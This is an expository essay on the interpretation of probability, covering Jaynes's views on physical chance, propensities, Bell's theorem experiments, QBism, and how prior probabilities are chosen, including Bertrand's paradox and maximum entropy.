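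Suppose someone reports only that 4 clicks came in the two minutes together. The probability of 1 click in the first minute and 3 in the second is 0.271 × 0.180, or 0.049, and the probability of 4 clicks in two minutes is 0.195. Given the report, the probability that exactly 1 click came in the first minute is therefore 0.049 / 0.195, or 0.25. The table repeats this calculation for every possible count and for a faster rate.

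| Clicks in first minute | Rate of 2, total unknown | Rate of 5, total unknown | Total of 4, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.034 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.084 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.175 | 0.0625 |
| 5 or more | 0.053 | 0.560 | 0 |

The last column is a *binomial distribution*, the same one that gives the number of heads in four tosses of a fair coin. In general, if N clicks came in the whole interval, the probability that n of them came in a part making up a fraction f of it is

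N! / (n! (N − n)!) × fⁿ × (1 − f)^(N − n)

The rate cancels out of this formula because changing it multiplies the probability of every way of splitting the four clicks by the same factor. A physicist who doesn't know the rate therefore gets the same answer, but her forward prediction becomes vaguer because she has to average over the possible rates.

So the rate, the only physical cause in the problem, drops out. The second minute's clicks can't have caused anything in the first minute, yet they help to determine the answer. Jaynes concluded that logical and physical dependence are very different, and the example proves that, but it doesn't prove that no probability is physical. The calculation starts from a rate, and a believer in chance can say that the rate is a real property of the source. Jaynes answered that one could write a hundred computer programs that produce these same frequencies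 even though a complicated rule fixes the time of every click from the times of the earlier ones. An experimenter who didn't know the rule would have almost no hope of finding it by collecting more clicks.

### A jar lid on a kitchen floor

Jaynes considered tossing a coin a problem in mechanics. The laws of physics and the coin's motion as it leaves the hand determine how it will land. People call the result random because they don't know that motion. To show this, he tossed the metal lid of a pickle jar about six feet into the air and let it fall on a linoleum floor, as he describes in *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994), a draft chapter of his book. The lid is heavier towards its closed face, so one would expect it to land mostly with its inside up, which he called heads.

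| Way of throwing | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wobbling, with heads kept uppermost in flight | 100 | 99 |
| Wobbling, with tails kept uppermost in flight | 50 | 0 |
| Spinning on its edge before falling over | 100 | 0 |
| Tumbling end over end | 100 | 54 |

The first two results depend on the conservation of angular momentum. If the thrower gives the lid the right twist, it seems to tumble wildly but shows the same face upwards until it lands, so Jaynes could choose the result. In the third method the off-centre weight decided the result, but in the opposite direction to the one most people would guess. In the fourth it made no detectable difference. He concluded that the lid has no probability of heads of its own, because the frequency of heads depends on how someone throws it.

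Jaynes rejected the idea that only a fair toss reveals the true probability, because he saw no way to define a fair toss except as one that produces the expected frequency, which is circular. He made the same point about bridge. A given player should hold both the jack of hearts and the seven of clubs in about one deal in 17. If the pair turned up three times as often, everyone would blame the shuffling rather than a special affinity between the two cards. A defender of physical probability could instead assign it to the starting conditions of each toss, but those have causes too, so the defender would have to assign it to still earlier conditions each time physicists learn more.

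Jaynes's measurements with the lid do refute the theory that a probability belongs to the object thrown. The American philosopher Charles Peirce described a die's probability this way in 1910, calling it the die's "would-be". Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, instead assigned the probability to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. On his view, Jaynes measured four arrangements, each with its own probability. Jaynes could reply that a complete description of a throw leaves nothing to chance, and that with an incomplete description the probability reflects whatever was omitted.

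This reply overlooks the mechanics of coin tossing. If a coin turns over every fortieth of a second and its time in the air varies by a tenth of a second or more from toss to toss, the flight times that give heads and those that give tails alternate in narrow bands. Almost any smooth spread of flight times then gives heads about half the time. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference*, a review of Jaynes's book, uses this insensitivity to the exact spread to explain why a coin's frequency looks like a property of the coin. Two people with different ideas about how the thrower's hand moves will both arrive at a probability near 1/2. Jaynes needed a practised technique to get a different frequency. The 1/2 therefore comes partly from the mechanics and only partly from ignorance, although a deterministic coin still needs some variation between throws to produce it.

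### Chance as a physical tendency

Popper proposed his theory in 1957 because quantum physicists give probabilities to single events, such as a probability of 1/2 that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years. He held that a probability is a tendency, or *propensity*, of an experimental arrangement. Philosophers have since disagreed about what the arrangement tends to produce. In long-run versions of the theory, the arrangement for throwing a fair die has a strong tendency to give a 3 in about a sixth of a long series of throws. In single-case versions, it has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to give a 3 on the next throw.

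Long-run propensities are easier to test, but they don't directly provide the probability for a single atom that Popper originally wanted. Single-case propensities do, but the philosopher Donald Gillies objects that statements about them can't be tested, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other critics compare the word "propensity" to a doctor's explanation in a Molière play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

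The American philosopher David Lewis connected chance to belief in 1980 with what he called the *Principal Principle*. In simplified form, if C is a reasonable person's initial degree of belief and ch is the physical chance, then

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

Someone who knows only that a coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads should believe to degree 1/2 that it will. This principle doesn't apply to someone who has already seen the coin land. It also explains how people can learn about chances by counting outcomes. If a high chance of heads should make a person expect many heads, then many heads are evidence of a high chance. De Finetti showed that exchangeability allows the same learning without assuming that chances exist.

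Lewis later offered an account of chance that doesn't need tendencies. He considered all the ways of summarising everything that ever happens in the universe, and defined chances as the probabilities in the summary that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with the facts. Lewis thought that a deterministic world has no chances between 0 and 1. Barry Loewer disagrees, because adding a probability distribution over starting conditions to Newton's laws greatly increases what the summary can predict while making it only slightly more complex. For Loewer, a coin can have a chance of 1/2 even though mechanics determines the result of every toss. Jaynes would use the same distribution and call it a description of our ignorance. The main objection to Lewis's account, which also applies to finite frequencies, is that what happens in a universe might not be representative of its chances.

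In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a difficulty that particularly affects propensities, now known as *Humphreys' paradox*. The probability calculus allows people to reverse conditional probabilities, whereas causes work in only one direction. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have an illness, and that a test is positive for 9 of them and for 99 of the 990 healthy people. By Bayes' theorem, someone who tests positive has a 9/108, or 1/12, probability of being ill. An ill person may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive result has no propensity to have come from an ill person, since the illness came first.

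Some propensity theorists responded by inventing a separate calculus for causal tendencies. Others use a version of the probability axioms in which the probability of B given A can exist without the probability of A given B. The simplest response is to accept that the 1/12 isn't a propensity, even though the numbers used to calculate it may be. The same response applies to the first-minute probabilities in Jaynes's counting example. Humphreys' paradox therefore supports Jaynes's view that many probabilities are only inferences, but forward probabilities could still be physical.

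### Jaynes's objection to Bell's theorem

Quantum mechanics gives the strongest case for physical chance. When a steady light shines on a metal surface, electrons come out at moments that no known property of the light determines. Jaynes remarked that a biologist would look for a second cause, and that biologists had found most enzymes, vitamins and viruses this way. Quantum physicists instead postulated that no second cause exists. Jaynes sided with Einstein, who thought quantum mechanics was incomplete and that a better theory would supply the missing causes. He thought Einstein's opponent, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, was right about a different question, what physicists can know.

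In 1964 the Northern Irish physicist John Bell found a way to test whether such causes could exist. A source sends two particles to distant stations. At each station an experimenter chooses one of two settings, *a* or *b* standing for the choice made there, and gets one of two results, A or B. Let λ stand for all the hidden facts about the particles. Bell argued that if no influence travels between the stations, then

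P(A, B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ)

Jaynes objected that the product rule gives P(A | B, a, b, λ) as the first factor, and that Bell was wrong to drop B and b. Bell dropped them because what happens at one station can't physically affect the other. But information about B might still change a reasonable person's probability for A, just as the total number of clicks changed the probabilities for the first minute. In Jaynes's view, only a logical inference travels faster than light. He also complained that Bell's argument left out local theories in which hidden variables oscillate in time, so that the exact interval between the two measurements decides the second result.

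Richard Gill, in *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position*, answers the first complaint with dice. In a large collection of pairs of dice, half the pairs are marked only 1, 2 and 3, and the other half only 4, 5 and 6. Someone picks a pair at random and sends one die to Amsterdam and the other to Baghdad. If the Amsterdam die shows a 2, someone in Baghdad who hears this learns that the die there is a low one. But someone who already knows the type of die learns nothing more from the Amsterdam throw. λ corresponds to the type. Jaynes relied on this kind of irrelevance in his forward calculation, where knowing the rate made the first minute's count useless for predicting the second.

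*On Bell-Like Inequalities for Testing Local Realism* (2014) likewise treats Bell's factorisation as an added physical hypothesis and finds no mistake in the use of probability. It allows that Jaynes may have understood this and doubted that the hypothesis captures locality. Potvin, in *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem*, concludes that Jaynes misunderstood the reasoning. Jaynes's position is harder to defend because he wanted causes that fix every result. If *a* and λ together fix A, then the probability of A given *a* and λ is either 0 or 1, and no information from the other station can change it, so Bell's formula follows.

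### Why prearranged results fail

The rest of Bell's argument is mostly counting. Each station has two settings, numbered 1 and 2, and each result is recorded as +1 or −1. The experimenters can choose the settings so that quantum mechanics predicts that the results agree about 85 per cent of the time when the first station uses setting 1 and the second uses setting 2. For each of the other three combinations, it predicts that they differ about 85 per cent of the time.

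Suppose the hidden facts fix in advance the result each station would get under either setting, x₁ or x₂ at the first station and y₁ or y₂ at the second. A product such as x₁y₂ is +1 if the two results agree and −1 if they differ. Multiplying the products for all four combinations gives +1, because every x and y appears twice, so the number of combinations that differ must be even. The quantum pattern has three that differ and one that agrees, so any prearranged results break the pattern for at least one combination in four. If coin tosses choose the settings, such results match the pattern at most 75 per cent of the time in the long run.

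Gill extends this to theories with clocks and memory, which deals with Jaynes's second complaint. He replaces the particles with computers that a sceptic may program however he likes. Between rounds, the computers can exchange all their data, synchronise their clocks and rewrite their programs. During a round, however, neither computer receives the other's setting, which a coin toss has just determined. Whatever the clocks show, each computer has one output ready for setting 1 and another for setting 2, so the limit of 75 per cent still applies. Gill proves that in 15,000 rounds the probability that such computers match the quantum prediction is below 1 in 10³². The proof assumes only that the coin tosses are fair, so he argues that the interpretation of probability plays no serious part in the controversy.

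Shortly before Jaynes published his objection, the physicist Steve Gull told him of a similar theorem, and Jaynes asked for a year to look for its hidden assumptions. *Clearing Up "Clearing Up Mysteries"* (2015), a blog post by an admirer of Jaynes's book, concludes after reading Gill that the matter is settled and that no classical explanation, time-dependent or otherwise, can give the quantum predictions.

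### The experiments since 2015

In 1998 Gregor Weihs and colleagues recorded 14,573 pairs of photons, particles of light. Averaged over the four combinations of settings, the results matched the quantum pattern 84 per cent of the time. But their detectors missed most of the photons, so the recorded pairs could have been unrepresentative. Earlier experiments had this or some other loophole. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (Gill, Helland and Jongejan, 2026) describes four experiments that each closed the main loopholes at once. The p-values for these experiments are calculated on the hypothesis that Bell's assumptions hold.

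| Experiment | Distance between stations | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | 1,280 m | 0.039 |
| Vienna, 2015 | 58 m | 3.7 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder, 2015 | 185 m | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Munich, 2017 | 398 m | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

In all four experiments, the stations finished measuring before light could have carried one station's setting to the other. Delft and Munich used a signal that marked each successful pair, so no trial went missing. Vienna and Boulder used efficient detectors and a version of Bell's inequality that tolerates some losses. Gill and colleagues recalculated the Munich p-value more accurately and got about 0.07, which makes Vienna and Boulder the strongest evidence.

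These experiments rule out a combination of three assumptions: that no influence travels between the stations, that a setting nobody chose would also have given a definite result, and that the choice of settings is independent of the hidden facts. At least one of them is false, but the data don't show which. Someone who rejects independence must believe that coin tosses, or whatever else picks the settings, are correlated with the hidden facts about the particles. Gill objects that such a theory can explain any result and that no experiment can exclude it completely. Someone who accepts that influences travel between the stations can adopt the theory of the American physicist David Bohm, in which hidden positions determine every result and probabilities come from ignorance of where the particles started. Gill gives up definite results for unchosen settings and accepts that some events have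 no local cause that explains their outcome.

Jaynes was right that no experiment could prove the absence of causes, since Bohm's deterministic theory has not been ruled out. But he was wrong to think that the local causes Einstein wanted were still possible. He could have kept determinism only by accepting faster-than-light influences, which he ridiculed as psychokinesis, or by accepting the conspiracy. His question about how hard physicists had looked for causes also has an answer, since the experiments tested a whole class of them at once.

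The interpretation of probability may still affect what people conclude about causation. Healey (2016), in *Local Causality, Probability and Explanation*, argues that Bell made implicit assumptions about probability that don't hold when physicists apply quantum mechanics, and that the theory accounts for the correlations without action faster than light. Even if he is right, prearranged local results can't produce the correlations, because the limit of 75 per cent depends only on counting.

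### Belief without hidden causes

A person can treat quantum probabilities as beliefs without expecting hidden causes. This is the position of *QBism*, a personalist school whose name was originally short for "quantum Bayesianism". *Redesigning quantum theory* describes quantum mechanics as a guide for someone who gambles on the consequences of her own actions. A quantum state expresses her degrees of belief. Quantum mechanics adds a consistency rule to the usual rules of probability, because measurements she doesn't make have no results.

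The new rule changes how she averages over possibilities. For the simplest quantum system, such as the spin of an electron, a particular reference measurement has four possible outcomes. Suppose she gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. She also plans a later yes-or-no measurement and gives "yes" a probability of 1 after the first outcome and 1/3 after each of the others. If she makes both measurements, her probability for "yes" is 1/2 × 1 + 3 × (1/6 × 1/3), or 2/3. If she skips the reference measurement, ordinary reasoning would still give 2/3, on the assumption that one of the four outcomes would have been true anyway. The quantum rule replaces each outcome's probability p with 3p − 1/2, so the four weights become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and her probability for "yes" becomes 1.

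QBists agree with Jaynes that probabilities describe a person's information or opinions. But they reject the missing causes he expected physics to find, and, like de Finetti, they allow people with the same evidence to hold different probabilities.

### Bayesian inference in a world with chances

Suppose that radium atoms decay by chance. A physicist finds an unlabelled source that averages either 2 or 4 clicks a minute, and she thinks the two equally probable. She counts 4 clicks in a minute. This count has probability 0.090 if the source is the weaker one and 0.195 if it is the stronger, so her probability that she has the stronger one rises from 1/2 to 0.68. The 0.090 and 0.195 may be physical chances, which the Principal Principle lets her use as likelihoods, but the 1/2 and 0.68 can't be, because the source is already one or the other. Bayes' theorem can combine both kinds of probability.

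Most of Jaynes's case for Bayesian inference would survive even if chance exists in nature. Physical chances would justify the frequentist's sampling distributions but not the refusal to give a hypothesis a probability, which rests on the frequentist definition of probability, as Neyman acknowledged. Jaynes would have to give up his claim that frequentists commit a fallacy whenever they call a process random. He would also have to give up the hope that a better-informed person can always predict better, since nobody could improve on a probability of 1/2 that a given radium atom will decay within 1,600 years.

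Few scientists outside physics deal with chances of this kind. Patients who take the same medicine react differently because their bodies differ in ways that nobody has measured. Jaynes pointed out that if a population's eating habits change, the frequency of cures may drift, and that tracking the drift could reveal the change. A doctor who assumes the cure rate is a fixed property of the drug would have no reason to expect the drift.

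## Where prior probabilities come from

The physicist with the unlabelled source gave each possible rate a probability of 1/2 before she counted any clicks. Bayes' theorem requires a prior probability like this but doesn't supply one. Savage used three cases to show how much the prior matters. A tea-taster like Fisher's, a musician who says he can tell a page of Haydn from a page of Mozart, and a drunk who says he can predict how a coin will land are each right ten times out of ten.

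In each case, someone who was guessing would do this well with probability 1/1,024. Yet most people would believe the musician, take the tea-taster seriously and think the drunk was lucky. If we assume for simplicity that a person with the ability never errs, ten successes multiply the odds that someone has it by 1,024. The priors in this table are rough guesses, but they reproduce those reactions.

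| Claimant | Prior probability of ability | After ten successes |
|---|---|---|
| Musician | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| Tea-taster | 0.1 | 0.991 |
| Drunk | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Twenty correct calls would bring the drunk's claim to about even odds, although by then most people would suspect a trick coin. In *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, Cook (2008) distinguishes a tiny prior from a prior of zero. Enough evidence can overcome a tiny prior, but no evidence can change a prior of zero, because zero times anything is zero.

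### What frequentists do with background knowledge

Frequentists also treat the drunk differently from the musician. They can design a harder test for him, with more tosses and a lower type I error rate. They build knowledge of how the data arise into the model. They can also exclude physically impossible values of a parameter, though this complicates their intervals. When unknown quantities vary across a real population, frequentists average over them. Suppose the true abilities in a school class average 60 marks and typically differ from that by 10, and exam scores typically differ from true ability by 10. A child who scores 80 has probably had some luck, and the best estimate of her ability is 70.

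Statisticians call this a *random effects* model. Kadane (2020), in *Exploration of Old Ideas*, points out that it puts a prior on each child's ability, and he asks why a frequentist who accepts a prior here should refuse one elsewhere. Neyman would answer as he did about the blood-sugar clinic. The spread of abilities is a frequency that the school can estimate from its pupils, whereas the drunk's prior of one in a million isn't the frequency of anything.

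In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes thought frequentists had rejected priors chiefly because nobody could offer a principle that made them objective, and that the dogma about the meaning of probability came later. He sympathised with this objection and wrote that personal probability "has no place in applied statistics". He considered an engineer's calculation of the stresses in a machine as good a guide to its reliability as a random experiment, but he wanted statisticians to use the facts behind the engineer's opinion rather than the opinion itself.

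Jaynes looked for rules that turn information into a prior, and he limited them to what he called *testable* information. Information is testable if, for any proposed prior, someone can check whether the prior agrees with it. "θ is less than 6" is testable. "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100" isn't, because even if Jones's reaction is relevant evidence about θ, there is no definite way to check a prior against it.

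### Three answers about one box of cubes

The oldest rule is Laplace's, which Keynes named the *principle of indifference*. It assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when nothing known favours one over another. This works well for a prize behind one of three doors, but it gives contradictory answers in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. The probability that a cube has a side of at most half a foot is 1/2 if the principle is applied to side length, but 1/8 if it is applied to volume.

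- If all side lengths from 0 to 1 foot are equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
- The same cubes have faces of up to 1 square foot, and a half-foot cube has a face of 1/4 square foot. If all face areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.
- They have volumes of up to 1 cubic foot, and a half-foot cube has a volume of 1/8. If all volumes are equally probable, the answer is 1/8.

The customer knows equally little about length, area and volume, so the principle supports all three answers. Its defenders say the problem is the list of alternatives. Fiorillo and colleagues hold that every probability comes from giving equal weight to indivisible possibilities, and that the hard part is specifying them. They accept that someone who distinguishes only "the sun will rise" from "the sun won't rise" must give each a probability of 1/2, and they blame the crude list for the silly result. This saves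 the principle by making the answer depend entirely on the list, but the cube factory's customer has no indivisible possibilities to count.

### Indifference between problems

Jaynes agreed that intuition about which events are equally probable is unreliable, and proposed applying indifference to *problems* instead. His rule was that equal states of knowledge get equal probabilities, so two people whose problems look the same to them must assign the same prior. He called the changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one its *transformation group*.

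Suppose two chemists want to know σ, the typical size of a balance's errors, and neither has any idea of it. One works in grams and the other in milligrams. Their problems look identical, so both must use the same prior f. But they are also describing one balance, so they must give the same probability to the same range of errors. If changing units multiplies every σ by a, then

f(σ) dσ = f(aσ) d(aσ), which means f(σ) = a f(aσ)

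Setting σ = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a for every a, so the prior must be proportional to 1/σ. This prior gives an error size between 1 and 2 milligrams the same probability as one between 1 and 2 grams, or in any other range from one value to twice that value. If the position is unknown and the two people measure it from different starting points, a similar argument gives a uniform prior. When both the position μ and the scale σ are unknown, the prior is again proportional to 1/σ.

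Jeffreys had already suggested this prior for positive quantities, because it keeps its form when σ is replaced by its square or cube. Jaynes argued that the prior applies because σ sets a scale, and that being positive isn't enough. The prior also removes the disagreement about the cubes, if the factory makes none with sides shorter than a quarter of a foot. It gives each doubling of length the same probability, so a side is as likely to be between 1/4 and 1/2 foot as between 1/2 and 1 foot. The probability that a side is shorter than half a foot is therefore 1/2, and calculating with areas or volumes gives the same answer.

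The rule fails if there is no smallest cube, because there are infinitely many doublings between 0 and 1 foot and they can't all have the same positive probability. A prior whose total is infinite is called *improper*, but the posterior it gives once data are included often adds up to 1. Jaynes regarded improper priors as idealisations. A chemist knows that some sizes of error are implausible for her balance, but the argument holds over the range where she is ignorant.

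Jaynes derived a surprising prior for an unknown success rate θ. He imagined a crowd of people with every sort of opinion about θ. They all hear the same new piece of evidence, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. He called the crowd totally confused if this leaves its distribution of opinions unchanged, and that distribution must be proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

With this prior, the probability of success on the next trial is the observed frequency, so 59 heads in 100 tosses give 0.59, where a uniform prior gives 0.588. The difference is much larger when a chemist sees one sample from an unlabelled jar dissolve in water. The uniform prior gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve. Jaynes's prior then puts practically all the weight on θ = 1, and a chemist would expect every sample to dissolve. The same reasoning would be absurd for a tea-taster who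 has named one cup correctly. Jaynes explained that his prior is for someone who doesn't yet know whether both outcomes are possible. After one success and one failure it becomes Laplace's uniform prior, which suits someone who knows that both are possible. "Complete ignorance" therefore covers at least two states of knowledge, and a statistician has to decide which one she is in.

### A chord drawn at random

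The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous case against the principle of indifference in 1889. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is that long exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. If all distances of the midpoint from the centre are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. If the chord joins two random points on the edge, it is 1/3. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, it is 1/4, because a circle of half the radius has a quarter of the area.

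In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has one right answer. He pictured long straws falling on a floor with a circle drawn on it. Bertrand didn't specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies, so a definite answer can't depend on any of these.

Requiring the same answer for circles of every size rules out 1/3. If 1/3 of the chords on a circle are long because their ends are evenly spread, then among the straws that also cross a circle with the same centre and half the radius, about 0.48 form long chords on that smaller circle. The answer is the same at every size only if the midpoint lies within a fraction a of the radius from the centre with probability a^q, for some positive number q. The answer is then (1/2)^q, which is 1/2 when q = 1 and 1/4 when q = 2.

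Shifting the circle slightly determines q. One straw makes chords with different midpoints on the old and shifted circles. The chords can have the same distribution on both circles only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, dropped broom straws from standing height onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords fitted Jaynes's formula closely. Jaynes explained that any other distribution would give different results on neighbouring circles, and a person who can't reliably hit a circle with a straw can't control the straws precisely enough to produce those differences.

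Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries. Jaynes assumed that the straw stays where it is when the circle shifts. If people instead throw darts, each marking the midpoint of a chord, then the dart stays in place when the circle shifts and the chord changes. Insensitivity to position then requires the darts to be evenly spread over the floor, and the answer is 1/4. In a third procedure, the experimenter picks a point on the edge, balances a pointed stick there and lets it fall. Drory did this 700 times. The stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were long, a proportion of 0.339. The symmetries give 1/3 for this procedure.

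So the symmetries don't determine how to choose the chords. Somebody has to pick a method, and Jaynes did so when he restated Bertrand's question in terms of straws, remarking that this "presumably" didn't distort it. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further. Under its strict version of the principle of indifference, the distribution only has to look the same from every direction, and the paper proves that this is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1.

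Jaynes's usual remedy of starting with finite sets doesn't help either. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (Churchill and Williams, 2026) restates the puzzle with finite collections of equally likely chords. For example, 66 chords join the 12 hour marks on a clock face, and 18 of them, or 3 in 11, are long. Drawing eight evenly spaced parallel chords in each of 12 directions instead gives 96 chords, half of them long.

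Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* describes two ways to resolve the paradox. One can split Bertrand's question into several clear ones, or show that it was already clear, as Jaynes tried to do. Shackel thinks that both Jaynes's attempt and the best-known attempt at splitting fail. In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) defends a version of splitting. He averages over every possible way of tossing a given object, and gets 1/2 for a stick, 1/3 for two pebbles on the edge and 1/4 for one pebble inside the circle. But he also proves that averaging can't determine which intervals count as equally long; that has to come from a physical description of the object.

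*Objectively derived default "prior" depends on stopping rule* (Kahrimanis, 2002) describes a walker who has dropped a light beacon somewhere along a straight trail. His friends on a watchtower measure the angle at which they see it flash. One friend starts by treating all angles as equally probable. Another objects that walkers drop things anywhere along a trail, so all distances along it should be equally probable instead. The objection is a good one because it rests on how the beacon got there. Physicists have no such account of how a constant of nature got its value.

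Drory still sees a use for Jaynes's method. Once an experimenter has said how she selects the chords, the symmetries of that procedure give the distribution, sometimes even when it is unclear which events to treat as equally probable. That is less than Jaynes claimed but more than von Mises allowed, since von Mises thought predicting how needles fall was outside the scope of probability theory. Jaynes admitted that his method cannot solve some problems. His example was a mixture of water and wine that is at least half wine. If all proportions of wine are equally probable, the mixture is at least three-quarters wine with probability 1/2. If all ratios of water to wine are equally probable, the probability is 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could be independent of all the missing details.

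### A die that averages 4.5

Scientists usually know something beyond a list of possibilities, and often it is an average. For this case Jaynes proposed *maximum entropy*. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is 0 when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally probable. The rule is to choose the distribution with the largest entropy among those that agree with the information. Jaynes's standard example, from lectures he gave in 1962, is to find the probability of each face on the next throw of a die whose throws have averaged 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5.

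Moving a small probability ε from face 2 to face 1, and another ε from face 2 to face 3, leaves the total and the average unchanged. If the entropy is at its maximum, neither this move nor its reverse can increase it, which implies p₂² = p₁p₃. The same relation holds for any three neighbouring faces, so each probability is a fixed multiple of the one before. An average of 4.5 requires a multiple of about 1.449.

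| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Jaynes supported the rule by counting the orders in which throws can occur. Suppose 20 throws add up to 90, an average of 4.5. They could be ten 4s and ten 5s, which can occur in 184,756 orders. They could also be one 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s, which is close to the proportions in the table and can occur in about 168 billion orders, 907,200 times as many. The gap widens rapidly with more throws, so if the average is the only constraint on the die, its frequencies over many throws will almost certainly be close to those in the table.

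A real die might have some other peculiarity, such as a worn edge that favours 3 and 4. Its frequencies would then keep differing from the table. Jaynes thought the rule was most useful in such cases, because the difference shows that a constraint is missing. His example was heat capacities. By 1900 physicists knew that Willard Gibbs's method, which Jaynes read as maximum entropy, predicted them wrongly. The missing constraint turned out to be that atoms can have only certain energies, which is the starting point of quantum theory.

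The cube factory problem recurs for quantities that vary continuously, because the entropy depends on whether one measures, for example, by length or by volume. Jaynes proposed measuring entropy relative to the ignorance prior from a transformation group, so any doubt about which group is right also applies to the maximum entropy result.

### A clash with Bayes' theorem

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony objected that maximum entropy doesn't fit with the rest of probability theory. If the robot has no information about the die's average, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6, so the probability of a 3 or a 4 is 1/3. Learning that the average is 4.5 lowers this to 0.28, and learning any other average except 3.5 also lowers it. But probability theory requires the robot's current probability to equal the mean of the probabilities it might have after learning the average,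 weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Since none of these is above 1/3, their mean can be 1/3 only if the lower ones have no weight. So the robot must have been certain that the average was 3.5, although it was supposed to know nothing about it.

Jaynes replied that the objection conflates two kinds of statement. "The average is 4.5" describes a probability distribution, not an event that might happen on a throw, so the robot can't use Bayes' theorem to condition on it. If the information is that 1,000 actual throws averaged 4.5, it describes an event, and the robot can condition on it as usual.

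This is a fair distinction, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. If the robot treats every possible sequence as equally probable and then conditions on the 1,000 throws, it gets almost exactly the probabilities in the table. But then it must have been nearly certain beforehand that the average would be below 4.5, since it gave an average of 4.5 or more a probability below 1 in 10⁷⁷. Friedman and Shimony complained of this near-certainty. Someone who began with an open mind about how the die was loaded would generally end with different numbers. In 1986 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that the two rules agree when the robot starts with equal probabilities and learns that some event has happened, such as the die showing an even number. He also showed that no exchangeable prior reproduces Jaynes's answers to the dice problem.

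A related weakness appears in Jaynes's 1968 derivations. If his robot knows only the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, maximum entropy makes the tosses independent, so the results of some tosses don't change its predictions for the others. De Finetti's exchangeability avoids this problem. Independence is reasonable for predicting frequencies in a gas, where the constraints are well known, but it is a poor starting point for learning about a coin.

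### The marginalization paradox

Improper priors led to another dispute. In 1973 the statisticians Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek found cases in which two Bayesians who seem to have the same relevant evidence reach different conclusions. In a simplified version, a clerk waits 1 minute for one customer and 4 minutes for the next. Either customers arrived at the same average rate throughout, or the rate fell to a quarter after the first customer arrived. The two hypotheses have equal priors, and nobody knows the original rate.

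Ann knows both times. She uses a uniform improper prior for the original rate, integrates over that rate, and finds a probability of 0.80 that the rate fell. Bob knows only the ratio of the two times, 4 to 1. The sampling distribution of the ratio doesn't depend on the original rate, so he needs no prior for it, and he gets 0.61. Ann's formula also uses the times only through their ratio, so it is hard to see why she and Bob disagree.

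This can't happen with a prior that adds up to 1. In a 1980 reply, Jaynes argued that Ann and Bob have different information and so needn't agree. The example also supports his general view that such paradoxes come from skipping the limit of finite sets. Suppose Ann's prior is uniform up to some enormous rate and zero beyond it. She then expects waits of a tiny fraction of a second. Waits of whole minutes surprise her, and this evidence multiplies the odds of the slower second rate by 2.5. Bob never sees the times, so he never gets that evidence. Her formula seems to depend only on the ratio because the cut-off is so far away.

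Seen this way, the paradox shows that a prior can look harmless and still be a strong assumption. A uniform prior on a rate, for example, expresses a strong belief that the rate is huge. With Jaynes's prior for rates, 1/λ, Ann gets 0.61 and agrees with Bob. But Jaynes's rule doesn't always avoid the paradox. For measurements with unknown mean μ and spread σ, his prior of 1/σ produces it when the question is about the ratio μ/σ, while 1/σ² does not. Dawid, Stone and Zidek were not persuaded by his reply. Even on his account, a prior that is uninformative for one question can be informative for another, so no single formula expresses ignorance about everything.

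### Priors as opinions

Personal Bayesians think the search for a rule to set priors was a mistake. Kadane holds that a prior represents what the analyst believes. Since readers may not share that belief, he thinks the analyst should explain and defend it like any other assumption. He objects to Jeffreys's habit of automatically giving a tested hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2, and would accept that value only from someone who actually believed it.

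Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, also used a frequentist idea to argue for priors. Frequentists call a method *admissible* if no other method does at least as well in every case and better in some. Savage thought that studying this requirement carefully led almost inevitably to personal probabilities, because the admissible methods are essentially those of someone with a prior. This is a good argument for having a prior but gives little help in choosing one. For example, always estimating a coin's probability of heads as 0.3, without looking at the tosses, is admissible because no other method does as well when the true probability is 0.3.

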